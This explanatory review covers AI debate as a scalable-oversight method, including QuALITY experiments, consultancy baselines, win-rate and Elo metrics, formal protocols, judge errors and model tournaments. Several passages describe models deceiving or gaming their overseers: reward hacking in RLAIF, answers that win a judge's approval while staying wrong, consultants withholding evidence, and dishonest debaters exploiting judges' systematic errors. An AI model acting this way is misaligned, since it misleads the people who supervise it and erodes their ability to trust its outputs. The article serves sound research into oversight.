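# Does AI debate help judges find the truth? The effects of debater strength, preference models and judges

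## How a debate experiment works and what it measures

AI debate is a method for supervising an AI system on questions whose answers the supervisor cannot check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers. A judge with less information or less ability than the debaters reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, hoping that if one debater lied, the other could expose the lie. Researchers have since run debates between people, between language models and, most recently, between models in training.

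Companies use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train AI assistants. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer that rate well more likely. This requires raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when raters cannot do this, the model learns to sound truthful without necessarily being truthful. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael gives the example of a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment, which a reader who does not understand the science cannot grade. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight.

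Using an AI rater instead of a human one does not remove the difficulty. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) think developers will naturally use one generation of model to grade the next. The newer model can then learn to exploit its grader's systematic errors and get high marks for wrong answers.

Researchers use questions with known answers so that they can score the experiment. They then put the judge at a disadvantage, most often by hiding a text from the judge.

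### One debate, from question to verdict

The hidden text usually comes from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading-comprehension dataset of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles that average some 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The question writers read each text in full. Other annotators then had only 45 seconds to answer each question, enough to skim the text or search for a keyword. The questions that most of these annotators got wrong, about half of the total, make up a subset called HARD. Readers with unlimited time scored 93.5% on the whole dataset and 89.1% on HARD, so careful readers mostly agree on the answers, even to questions that skimmers get wrong.

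Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, turned these questions into debates. They used only science-fiction stories, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, so that judges would be unlikely to know the plots. They kept questions that every annotator with ample time answered correctly but fewer than half of those under time pressure did. From each question's four answer options, they kept the correct one and the wrong one that annotators found most tempting.

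One of their debates is about a story with a boy named Eddie and his neighbor Teena. The question is what role Teena plays in the first two chapters. In both answers, she joins Eddie on a hike. Debater A defends the correct answer, that they look for uranium, find no radioactivity and eat lunch. Debater B argues that Eddie spends the hike teaching her about isotopes. Both debaters can read the story, but the human judge cannot.

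In the first round the debaters write at the same time, with at most 150 words each. A quotes a line about searching for most of the morning and another about eating sandwiches. B quotes Eddie explaining how scientists make elements radioactive. Each then reads the other's opening. In the second round A objects that the conversation about isotopes takes place at dinner, after the hike, and quotes Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. B replies that the hike was also a lesson, and quotes more of the explanation. By the third round B claims only that Teena goes on learning throughout the story, wherever the conversation happened. The judge picks A with 85% confidence, remarking that the isotope conversation seems to take place at dinner.

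A small program checks the quotations. It strips punctuation and capital letters from each quote and searches the story for the exact string. The judge sees matching quotes marked as verified and all others as unverified, and is told to trust only the verified ones. The program can confirm that the words occur in the story, but not which scene they come from or what they prove. B's isotope passage was misleading for this reason, and it took a second quotation, from an opponent with a reason to look for one, to show the passage's context.

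When Khan and colleagues removed the quotes from the debates, judge accuracy fell, because a debater with the wrong answer could now invent a story in which that answer was true. Accuracy rose above its level in the normal format when they kept the quotes and removed the arguments instead. At least for these stories and models, the quotes seem to have helped the judge more than the arguments did.

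Debates with an AI judge need two more precautions. AI judges tend to favor longer arguments, and some favor whichever answer appears in a particular position. Khan and colleagues therefore enforced strict word limits and had the AI judge read every debate twice, with the debaters' order swapped the second time.

### What to compare a debate with

Guessing between two options gives 50% accuracy on average. A more informative baseline is direct answering, in which the judge sees only the question and the options. For hidden-text questions there is also a ceiling, which is the same judge's accuracy after reading the story. In Khan and colleagues' main comparison, the AI judge scored 48% without help and 92.5% with the story. The baseline matters most when the judge might already know something relevant. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) argues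 for recording what the judge believes before the debate, because a high score afterwards may only reflect what the judge already knew.

The other common comparison is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. A single adviser argues for one answer, and the judge may question the adviser but hears from no opponent. The experimenters assign the adviser the correct answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. They also double the adviser's length limit so that the judge has as much to read as in a debate.

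A consultancy from Khan and colleagues' human trials shows how a judge can be misled when there is no opponent to quote the evidence a consultant leaves out. The question was why nobody in a small town had heard of a man named Haron Gorka. He was a visitor from another star, and a line in the story mentions centuries of travel between star systems. The consultant, assigned to argue that Gorka was using a false name, never quoted that line. The judge asked whether Gorka might be an interstellar visitor, then whether there was any evidence that the name was false. The consultant replied confidently that the post office and the police had not heard of him, and the judge accepted the false-name answer. A judge in this position cannot tell an honest consultant who has no contrary evidence from a dishonest one who is withholding it.

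Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a rater relies on one unreliable expert and cannot check its claims. This probably understates the reliability of current assistants, which are right more than half the time on many questions. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, concede that consultancy is likely a weak baseline for this reason. Still, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something structured like a consultancy. If a debate format beats consultancy but not the unaided judge, the experiment shows that an opponent limits the damage a bad adviser can do, but not that the judge gained anything by listening. More recent work tends to include both comparisons. For example, Elasky, Nakasako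 and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, test whether a weaker judge produces better reward labels with debate than with either consultancy or the proposed answer alone.

### Two ways for a judge to be weaker

The QuALITY setup creates an information asymmetry because the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot. The judge may otherwise be as capable as the debaters, or even be the same model. In a capability asymmetry, everyone sees the same material, such as a mathematics problem, but the judge is the weaker reasoner.

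These tests are quite different, because a judge who cannot see the story relies on the debaters for every fact, while a judge looking at a mathematics problem can try to solve it and ignore the debate. Mathematics debates also have no equivalent of the quote checker, since a string search cannot verify a step of reasoning. Kenton and colleagues (2024) argue that the eventual gap between people and superhuman AI will involve reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge as well as access to documents, and they ran experiments of both types. Judges did better with debate than unaided when an article was hidden from them, but results were mixed when there was no article to hide. Success on hidden stories is therefore weak evidence that debate helps judges assess reasoning.

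### Win rates, ratings and accuracy

A debater's win rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks that debater's answer:

win rate = questions on which the judge picks the debater's answer ÷ all questions debated

Some answers are easier to defend than others, so experimenters run each match twice, with the debaters swapping sides, and average the two win rates to measure persuasiveness. This measure is especially useful because experimenters can compute it without knowing the correct answers, and debate is meant for questions whose answers are unknown.

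To compare many debaters at once, researchers borrow the Elo rating from chess. Each debater gets a single number, and the difference between two numbers gives the expected win rate:

expected win rate of debater 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁) ÷ 400))

Here R₁ and R₂ are the two debaters' ratings. Khan and colleagues chose the ratings that minimized the squared differences between predicted and observed win rates. Only the gaps between ratings affect the predictions, so they fixed one reference model, Claude 2.1 without any enhancement, at zero. Their strongest setup in the human trials, GPT-4-Turbo with the best of 16 sampled arguments, had a rating of 141. The exponent is −141 ÷ 400, or about −0.35. Ten to that power is about 0.44, so the predicted win rate against the reference model is 1 ÷ 1.44, or about 69%.

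A rating summarizes a debater's results against several opponents, so its win rate against any one of them can differ from what the rating predicts. GPT-3.5-Turbo, also with the best of 16 arguments, had a rating of −60, which predicts a 41% win rate against the reference model. Its actual win rates against that model were 42%, 50% and 53% under three AI judges.

Experimenters who know the correct answers can fit two ratings for each debater, one for debates when it defends the correct answer and one for debates when it defends an incorrect answer. The correct-side advantage is the first rating minus the second.

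Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge ends with the correct answer. Khan and colleagues measure it in debates between two copies of the same model. The copies are evenly matched, so each wins about half the debates once they have swapped sides, however skilled they are. Judge accuracy in these debates is therefore how often the copy defending the correct answer wins. For consultancy, they average judge accuracy over cases where the consultant is assigned the correct answer and cases where it is assigned an incorrect one.

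Judge accuracy can also be high because debaters concede. Models that RLHF has made more honest often do this when they have to defend a wrong answer. Accuracy then rises toward 100%, but the experiment doesn't show whether a determined liar could mislead the judge. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend tuning debaters for Elo rating instead of judge accuracy.

Policy accuracy belongs to training experiments. It is the share of correct answers that the trained model itself gives, whatever the judge decides. ("Policy" is the usual term for a model undergoing reinforcement learning.)

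Finally, performance gap recovered puts a result on a scale between a low baseline and a high reference point:

performance gap recovered = (result − low baseline) ÷ (high reference − low baseline)

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced the measure in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study of strong models that learn from weaker models' labels. In Khan and colleagues' debates, the low baseline is the accuracy of the unaided judge (48%) and the high reference is the accuracy of the judge with the story (92.5%). Debate brought the AI judge to 75.6%, so the calculation is (75.6 − 48) ÷ (92.5 − 48), or about 62%. Kenton and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to a trained model's accuracy in mathematics. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% with training against an AI judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the true answers, so the formula gives about 45%. Although the two percentages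 are similar, the first reflects a gain of nearly 28 points for a judge and the second a gain of about 2 points for a trained model.

### Three questions about whether debate works

To test whether debate beats a baseline, experimenters keep the models fixed and compare debate with consultancy or with giving the judge no help.

Testing whether judge accuracy rises as debaters get stronger requires a range of debaters, with the procedure and the judge held fixed. Showing that judges are more accurate with debate than with consultancy is not enough. Khan and colleagues found that judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, so debate's lead over consultancy could grow even if accuracy with debate did not improve.

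Finding out whether learning to win debates makes a model itself more accurate requires a training run, but not every training run can measure this. A QuALITY debater defends whichever side it is assigned and gives no answer of its own, so its policy accuracy is undefined unless someone also asks it the question directly. Kenton and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by having the model write a solution to a mathematics problem, which a second copy then attacks. In their comparison runs without the attacking copy, rewards from the judge kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell, so the judge's approval can't replace a measurement of accuracy. Julian Michael said in his talk that improving the models' accuracy is the goal still to be reached, since the experiments he reviewed had made supervisors more accurate.

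A "stronger" debater can mean several things. Experimenters can use a better base model, such as GPT-4-Turbo instead of GPT-3.5-Turbo. They can improve the instructions, for instance by giving the debater private space to plan its argument. They can also use few-shot prompting, which adds a few worked examples to the model's input without changing the model. They can use more computation on sampling, as in best-of-N, which generates N arguments and uses the one that a scoring model rates highest. Or they can train the debater. Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as transcripts of winning arguments. Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own arguments, gives each a numerical reward, and adjusts the model to make high-reward arguments more likely.

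Using a better base model and using best-of-N sampling can both raise a debater's Elo rating, but they improve different skills. A better base model probably understands the story better and argues better. Best-of-N sampling doesn't change the model's comprehension. It selects the arguments that the scoring model rates as most convincing. If judge accuracy rises with a better base model, better comprehension may explain part of the gain, and the same gain might not appear when a fixed model only gets better at winning debates.

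## Formal arguments on whether stronger debaters should help

The expectation that better debaters will lead to better verdicts goes back to the original proposal, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). It describes a zero-sum game, in which one debater's gain is the other's loss. The judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. Unlike in most later experiments, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one.

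The debate proposal depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. Where the claim holds, a liar can expect to lose, so both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange leaves out nearly everything about the two places, but it can still settle the question if each debater has made the strongest point available, which takes skill. If Bob had not known about the expedited service, the judge would have picked Alaska for a bad reason.

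To see how far debate could go, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. The algorithm must run in polynomial time, so its running time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, it can answer the questions in a class called P. If a single adviser proposes solutions for it to check, it can answer those in NP, a class that includes P and probably much more. If the number of debate rounds can also grow polynomially, optimal debaters let the judge decide every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

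Counting the prime numbers in a large range shows how this works. Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is wrong too, and Bob picks that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way. With a million numbers, about 20 splits lead to a single number. The judge only has to add each pair of counts and check whether that last number is prime.

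Irving and colleagues call these complexity results analogies. The theorem assumes optimal play and a judge who applies a fixed rule without mistakes. It does not imply that judges become steadily more accurate as debaters approach optimal play. Irving and colleagues hoped that nearly optimal debaters would be honest, but had no solid argument for this. They also needed the debaters to be about equally strong, since a much stronger debater might tell lies that the opponent cannot refute.

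The judge also has to be good enough. Irving and colleagues inferred that above some threshold of judge performance, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can achieve, but they did not know whether people meet that threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, credits a 2019 paper by Irving and Amanda Askell with the related idea that debate helps only judges with some minimum ability.

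The 2018 paper includes one small experiment with near-optimal debaters. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were picked at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, using a search program that could consult the judge. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to commit to one wrong digit in advance, and 74.4% without that rule. Neither debater could lie about a pixel, so the judge had reliable evidence, much like the verified quotes in the QuALITY debates.

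### Gains on the correct side and on the wrong side

Real debaters fall short of optimal play, and the Elo formula shows what has to improve for the judge to benefit. In self-play, judge accuracy is the win rate of the copy defending the correct answer, so the formula predicts it from the model's two ratings:

judge accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((incorrect-side rating − correct-side rating) ÷ 400))

A correct-side advantage of 100 points gives 64% accuracy, however high the two ratings are. An advantage of 200 points gives 76%, and reaching 90% takes about 382 points. The ratings below are invented to show how a debater's improvement can affect the judge's accuracy.

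| Invented case | Correct-side rating | Incorrect-side rating | Predicted judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debater | 100 | 0 | 64% |
| Equal gains on both sides | 300 | 200 | 64% |
| Larger gain on the correct side | 300 | 100 | 76% |
| Larger gain on the wrong side | 200 | 200 | 50% |

In the last three rows, the debater is much stronger overall than the original, but the judge does better in only one of them. So raising a debater's overall Elo rating, as Khan and colleagues recommend, helps the judge only if the debater improves more at defending correct answers than at defending wrong ones. Whether it does is an empirical question that can be settled by tournaments between models.

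Consultancy has a different formula because the consultant has no opponent. The judge is right when a consultant with the correct answer wins or one with a wrong answer loses, and each kind of consultant appears half the time:

judge accuracy = ½ × (win rate when right + 1 − win rate when wrong)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a consultant wins 90% of the time when right and 50% when wrong, so the judge's accuracy is 70%. A more persuasive consultant wins 95% and 75% of the time, and accuracy falls to 60%, because the consultant has improved more on the wrong side than on the right one. In self-play debate, the two sides' win rates on a question always add up to 100%, so they cannot both rise. Having an opponent therefore removes this way for persuasion to mislead the judge, but the wrong side's win rate can still rise while the correct side's falls.

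*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) gives a real example of one-sided persuasion. Zhou trained Qwen3 models on grade-school mathematics, using the models' own judgments of their answers as the reward. The share of answers the judge approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. By the end, at least 74% of answers were wrong but approved.

### Measuring how far a protocol favors the truth

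Judge accuracy can also be high for reasons unrelated to oversight. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would score very well even though the judge would also believe a dishonest model.

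They propose measuring the agent score difference instead, which is how much more an AI earns by arguing for the truth:

agent score difference = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

Here p_true is the probability that the judge gives the correct answer after an AI has argued for it, and p_false is the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after the AI has argued for that answer in a separate session. If p_true is 0.8 and p_false is 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero and the AI has no incentive to be honest.

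In a debate where identical debaters write at the same time, the judge sees the same transcript whichever debater the experimenters are scoring. The two probabilities then add to 1, and the measure rises and falls with the judge's confidence in the correct answer. For consultancy, the measure may add less than it seems to. The logarithm can become infinite, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use squared errors in their experiments, and their formula simplifies to 2 × (p_true − p_false). If a consultant is assigned each side half the time, this formula ranks protocols exactly as the judge's average probability for the correct answer does. The measure is more useful when the AI can choose its own side, because it does not depend on how honest today's models are.

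They tested it on 100 grade-school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and five agents, some of which had a calculator that the judge lacked. Debate had the largest agent score difference. Consultancy did worse than an unaided judge, which suggests that talking with the consultant made this judge easier to mislead. Agents that earned higher scores also had larger score differences in debate, but not in consultancy. This is consistent with the hope that stronger debaters favor the truth, though the experiment was small and the dishonest agents were ordinary models instructed to argue for a wrong answer.

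### Flaws that neither debater can find

The PSPACE theorem assumes that Bob has unlimited computing power, so he can always find the false step in Alice's argument. In 2020 Elizabeth Barnes described what happens when he can't find it, now called the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a number that is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but does not reveal its factors.

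Alice falsely claims that the number is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into intervals and claims that no interval contains a factor. At least one interval does, but Bob would have to factor the number to find out which. RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on this being hard. If Bob picks an interval anyway, Alice divides it again. Both debaters know that the argument has a flaw, but neither can find it. Equal strength is no longer enough to protect the judge, and making both debaters stronger helps only if their ability to find flaws grows faster than their ability to hide them.

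*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a protocol in which the debater arguing for the correct answer always has the larger expected payoff, even if that debater can use only efficient strategies. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, this guarantee means that a dishonest debater gains nothing from exponentially greater resources. However, the protocol requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. For a large piece of software, they would have to explain how and why every part works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) consider this a significant sacrifice, because the original idea was to examine only a small part of an argument too long to write out.

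In their own protocol, prover-estimator debate, the prover Alice breaks her claim into subclaims. The estimator Bob gives each one a probability instead of looking for the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and states whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. She earns a reward if Bob's estimates prove inconsistent in the direction she named. Human judgment settles the last round.

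Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims and one is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, about which Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, he is off by at most 1 point. Alice therefore gains little by hiding the flaw from Bob, because she would have to find it herself to get a large reward.

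Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win with a suitable argument. They also prove that Bob can, on average, keep a dishonest Alice from profiting, with computing effort comparable to hers. The guarantees have several conditions:

- Alice must be able to answer every subclaim in her honest argument.
- Her argument must be stable, so that small changes in the probabilities of subclaims cannot overturn the conclusion. If the only arguments for a true claim are unstable, the protocol rejects the claim.
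- Each step can have only a few subclaims, because Bob's computing costs grow exponentially with their number.
- Bob's strategy may depend on Alice's, so he has to adapt to her after she has settled on one.

The original main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected. Learning to play the game is another problem. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small models on it but did not succeed.

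### What checking an argument costs

The three researchers who corrected the theorem later helped design a simpler protocol, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Bob wins if he shows that Alice's conclusion is too sensitive to errors in her subclaims. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of her argument.

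For example, Alice claims that most published papers support some statistical assumption, and that two thirds of them do. If at most half do, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counts in her favor, so checking one of those at random has at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing her. If she claims a majority of 50 papers out of 99, a single error could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, she loses for relying on such a narrow margin.

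The chances multiply when arguments have several levels. With three levels like the first example, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, so about 190 repetitions would catch it with 95% probability. If each step had 99 subclaims, checking everything would require judging about 970,000 claims. Bob never needs to know which subclaim is false. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other debater does, whereas the guarantee against a dishonest Alice in prover-estimator debate holds only on average.

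Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if the only way to learn a human judgment is to ask for it. Under this assumption, a more capable Bob cannot overcome the limit, and Alice has to find a less sensitive argument. That may be impossible for many correct claims. In a 100-step proof where every step must hold, checking one step at random has only a 1% chance of finding a single false step.

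With all-powerful debaters, the judge's work is far lighter. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. They use cross-examination, an idea from OpenAI's research in late 2019 that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*. Alice writes out the result of every step in a computation, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob chose and checks only that step:

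bits read ≤ log₂(number of steps) + 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove that, for every problem that debate can solve in theory, a judge can reach a decision by reading a number of bits that grows only logarithmically with the length of the input. In an argument of about a million simple logical steps, the judge needs 20 bits to locate the disputed step and 3 to check it. A human judge may still need a long time to understand that step, which a count of bits doesn't measure.

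### Judges with systematic errors

All these protocols rely on correct human judgments at the end. In a 2026 paper on judge hacking, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata examined what happens when judges make systematic errors. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that they show such errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that they suggest diverse juries might reduce the risk.

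A dishonest debater can exploit a judge's errors even when the judge's average error rate is low. If a debate could end on any of 1,000 claims and the judge is reliably wrong about ten of them, the judge would be wrong 1% of the time when debates ended on random claims. But a dishonest debater who can steer every debate to one of those ten would always win, and a stronger debater is probably better at steering. Something similar happened in the 2018 digit experiment, where successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9. The debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest debater could not point to the empty space where an 8 would have had a line.

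Irving and colleagues had already suggested taking a majority vote among several judges. This works well if the judges are usually right and their errors are independent. If each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority of three judges is right about 65% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98%. But if each judge is right about a claim only 40% of the time, the majority of three is right about 35% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 2%. A large jury is therefore worse than a single judge against a debater who can find claims that most people get wrong.

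AI judges often make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) examined juries of copies of one model, which graded answers without debate. On one benchmark, the correlation between the jurors' errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models, where 1 would mean they always erred together. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-model jury was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. Neither study ran the harder test of including a debater that looks for the jurors' shared mistakes.

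## Tournaments between models of different strength

A tournament can show whether getting stronger helps debaters more when they argue for the correct answer than when they argue for a wrong one. Khan and colleagues ran one in December 2023, with models far weaker than the newest ones. They built 20 debaters from four base models: seven versions of GPT-4-Turbo, seven of Claude 2.1, five of GPT-3.5-Turbo and one of Claude 1.3. Versions of the same model differed mainly in how much extra computation they used for each argument.

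Some versions used best-of-N sampling, with N as high as 32. GPT-4-Turbo scored the candidate arguments without having read the story. It saw each candidate next to a dummy reply in which the opponent only insisted on being right, and the score was the probability it gave to the candidate's side. GPT-4-Turbo also judged the tournament, so this method came close to tailoring arguments to the judge.

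Other versions used critique-and-refinement. A critic that had read the story wrote up to 16 critiques of a draft argument, a scoring model chose the most helpful one, and the debater revised its draft. Two versions combined both methods.

### Ratings and accuracy on QuALITY

Khan and colleagues paired debaters using the Swiss system from chess, which matches players with similar records and avoids rematches. Four rounds took 40 matches, compared with 190 if every debater had played every other. In each match, two debaters argued both sides of 291 questions. Afterwards, each debater faced a copy of itself on 400 other questions, so the ratings and the judge's accuracy were measured on different questions.

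These are some of the results with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge:

| Debater | Opponent | Debater's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 32 | GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 8 | 81.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 16 | GPT-3.5-Turbo, single argument | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, single argument | Claude 2.1, single argument | 58.2% |
| Claude 2.1, single argument | GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 16 | 57.7% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | Claude 2.1, best of 16 | 53.5% |
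| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 32 | 50.5% |

The base model was the best predictor of persuasiveness. The five versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo took the last five places, below even Claude 2.1 with a single argument. Sampling also made a large difference. Claude 2.1 with the best of 16 arguments finished fourth, ahead of GPT-4-Turbo with the best of four.

For GPT-4-Turbo, the gains levelled off after best-of-16. Its win rates in matches between best-of-8, best-of-16 and best-of-32 were all within one percentage point of 50%. Khan and colleagues suspect that the setting they used to generate 32 different arguments made the arguments too varied to bring further gains. Critique-and-refinement helped less than best-of-N, which suggests that these models were better at recognizing a good argument than at writing useful criticism.

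On these stories, debaters were better at persuading the judge, as measured by their ratings, when they defended the correct answer. This advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. When debaters faced copies of themselves, judge accuracy also rose with their overall rating.

Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy and with no help, using one of the strongest debaters, GPT-4-Turbo with the best of 16 arguments. The AI judge was right 76% of the time with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% with no help. The comparison used only 47 questions, so each figure has a standard error of up to about 7 points, and consultancy's small lead over no help could be chance. Debate's lead is much larger, and it remained when they repeated the comparison on the 400 self-play questions.

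### Stronger consultants and less accurate judges

With consultants, by contrast, judge accuracy fell as best-of-N sampling made them more persuasive, because consultants arguing for the wrong answer gained more than those arguing for the correct one.

Khan and colleagues suggest this is because models trained with RLHF already argue well for correct answers and badly for incorrect ones, so most of the room for improvement is in arguing for incorrect answers. Sampling many arguments also gives a model more chances to produce a deceptive one.

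Part of the decline is arithmetic. Suppose that consultants win 80% of the time on average over both kinds of assignment. Even if those with the correct answer always win, those with the wrong answer must win 60% of the time, so the judge can be right at most 70% of the time. The general limit, for average win rates of 50% or more, is:

highest possible judge accuracy = 150% − consultants' average win rate

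If a consultant always wins, the judge learns nothing from them and is right only 50% of the time. Khan and colleagues added this endpoint to their data when they fitted a line to the consultancy results. Self-play debate has no such limit, so the slopes for consultancy and debate are not quite comparable, but they still point to a real danger when judges agree with every consultant.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in one-sided conversations with people. They had AI models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. In one experiment, a scoring model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. With open-source Llama models, this increased the shift in opinions by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22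 points.

The inaccuracy was probably a by-product. The selected replies contained more factual claims, and conversations with more claims tended to be more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. These conversations had no opponent to challenge false claims, so they resemble consultancy much more than debate.

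### Beyond one set of stories

When the debate results came out, one critic publicly argued that the abstract overstated them. The abstract said that debate consistently helped models and people answer questions, but did not mention that this result came from one dataset, where the debaters could read something that the judges could not. The critic also noted that debate had failed on other tasks. The critic thought a more natural test would use physics questions and a weaker judge, and compare debate with letting that judge solve the problems alone.

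Khan and colleagues agreed that their abstract needed more caveats, and the published version limits the claim to QuALITY. In the appendix, they report testing GPT-4 as both debaters and judge on ten standard benchmarks, with no text hidden from the judge. Debate beat the best single-model method on only one, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. They also report that when GPT-4 debated before a weaker judge, Claude 2, the judge did no better than it did alone.

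The team did not consider these failures strong evidence against debate, since they had spent only a few weeks on those tasks. They thought judges weaker than GPT-4 could not follow the debates well enough. On questions hard enough for GPT-4 to need help, GPT-4 debaters lacked the knowledge to argue well. The team acknowledged that they had tested the link between debater strength and judge accuracy only on QuALITY, and hoped someone would try other datasets.

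Kenton and colleagues (2024) did so the same year. They used nine tasks, with 128 questions from each, and about 5 million model calls in all. The tasks fall into three groups:

- In three tasks, the judge could not see a text that the debaters had. These were QuALITY, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles, and a set of very hard science questions for which the debaters could read an expert's explanation.
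- Five tasks had no hidden text. They covered mathematics, logic, college subjects, common falsehoods and the same science questions without the explanation.
- One task combined text and images, which the judge could also see.

Their main experiments used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and varied the judge. Debate beat consultancy on every task.

Kenton and colleagues compared Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with the best of four arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 512 pairings of these debaters. Every debater had an advantage when arguing for the correct side. On the hidden-text tasks, this advantage was slightly larger for stronger debaters, and the judge was more accurate with them. On the tasks without a hidden text, the debaters' ratings were closer together and judge accuracy changed little. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the QuALITY trend may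 not generalize well to other tasks.

They suggest that a judge who cannot see the text depends more on what the debaters say. They found another possible reason when they examined 12 logic debates in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, picked the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge had not used this information, so a stronger debater may be of little help to such a judge.

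The test had some weaknesses that could have hidden a trend. The debaters gave only opening arguments, so they could not respond to each other and expose errors, which is how debate is supposed to work. The 512 pairings also amount to only 64 for each of the eight tasks without images. The Gemini judges gave GPT-3.5 lower ratings than its general ability would suggest, perhaps because they preferred the writing of models related to them.

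### Persuasion, knowledge and honesty

Even on QuALITY, the correlation does not show that persuasiveness made the judge more accurate. GPT-4-Turbo probably understands a long story better than GPT-3.5-Turbo does. Khan and colleagues also found that most of its quotes were genuine, while weaker debaters more often invented quotes or repeated old ones. A judge who gets more genuine evidence may reach better verdicts even if the debaters are no better at rhetoric.

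The 20 debaters are also not independent, because they are variants of four models. A correlation across all 20 therefore depends heavily on a few differences between those models.

Comparing versions of the same model is a better test, because best-of-N sampling does not change the model's knowledge. When Khan and colleagues plotted only the best-of-N versions of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, judge accuracy still rose with win rate. This is their best evidence that selecting for persuasion helps the judge, but it comes from at most nine debaters.

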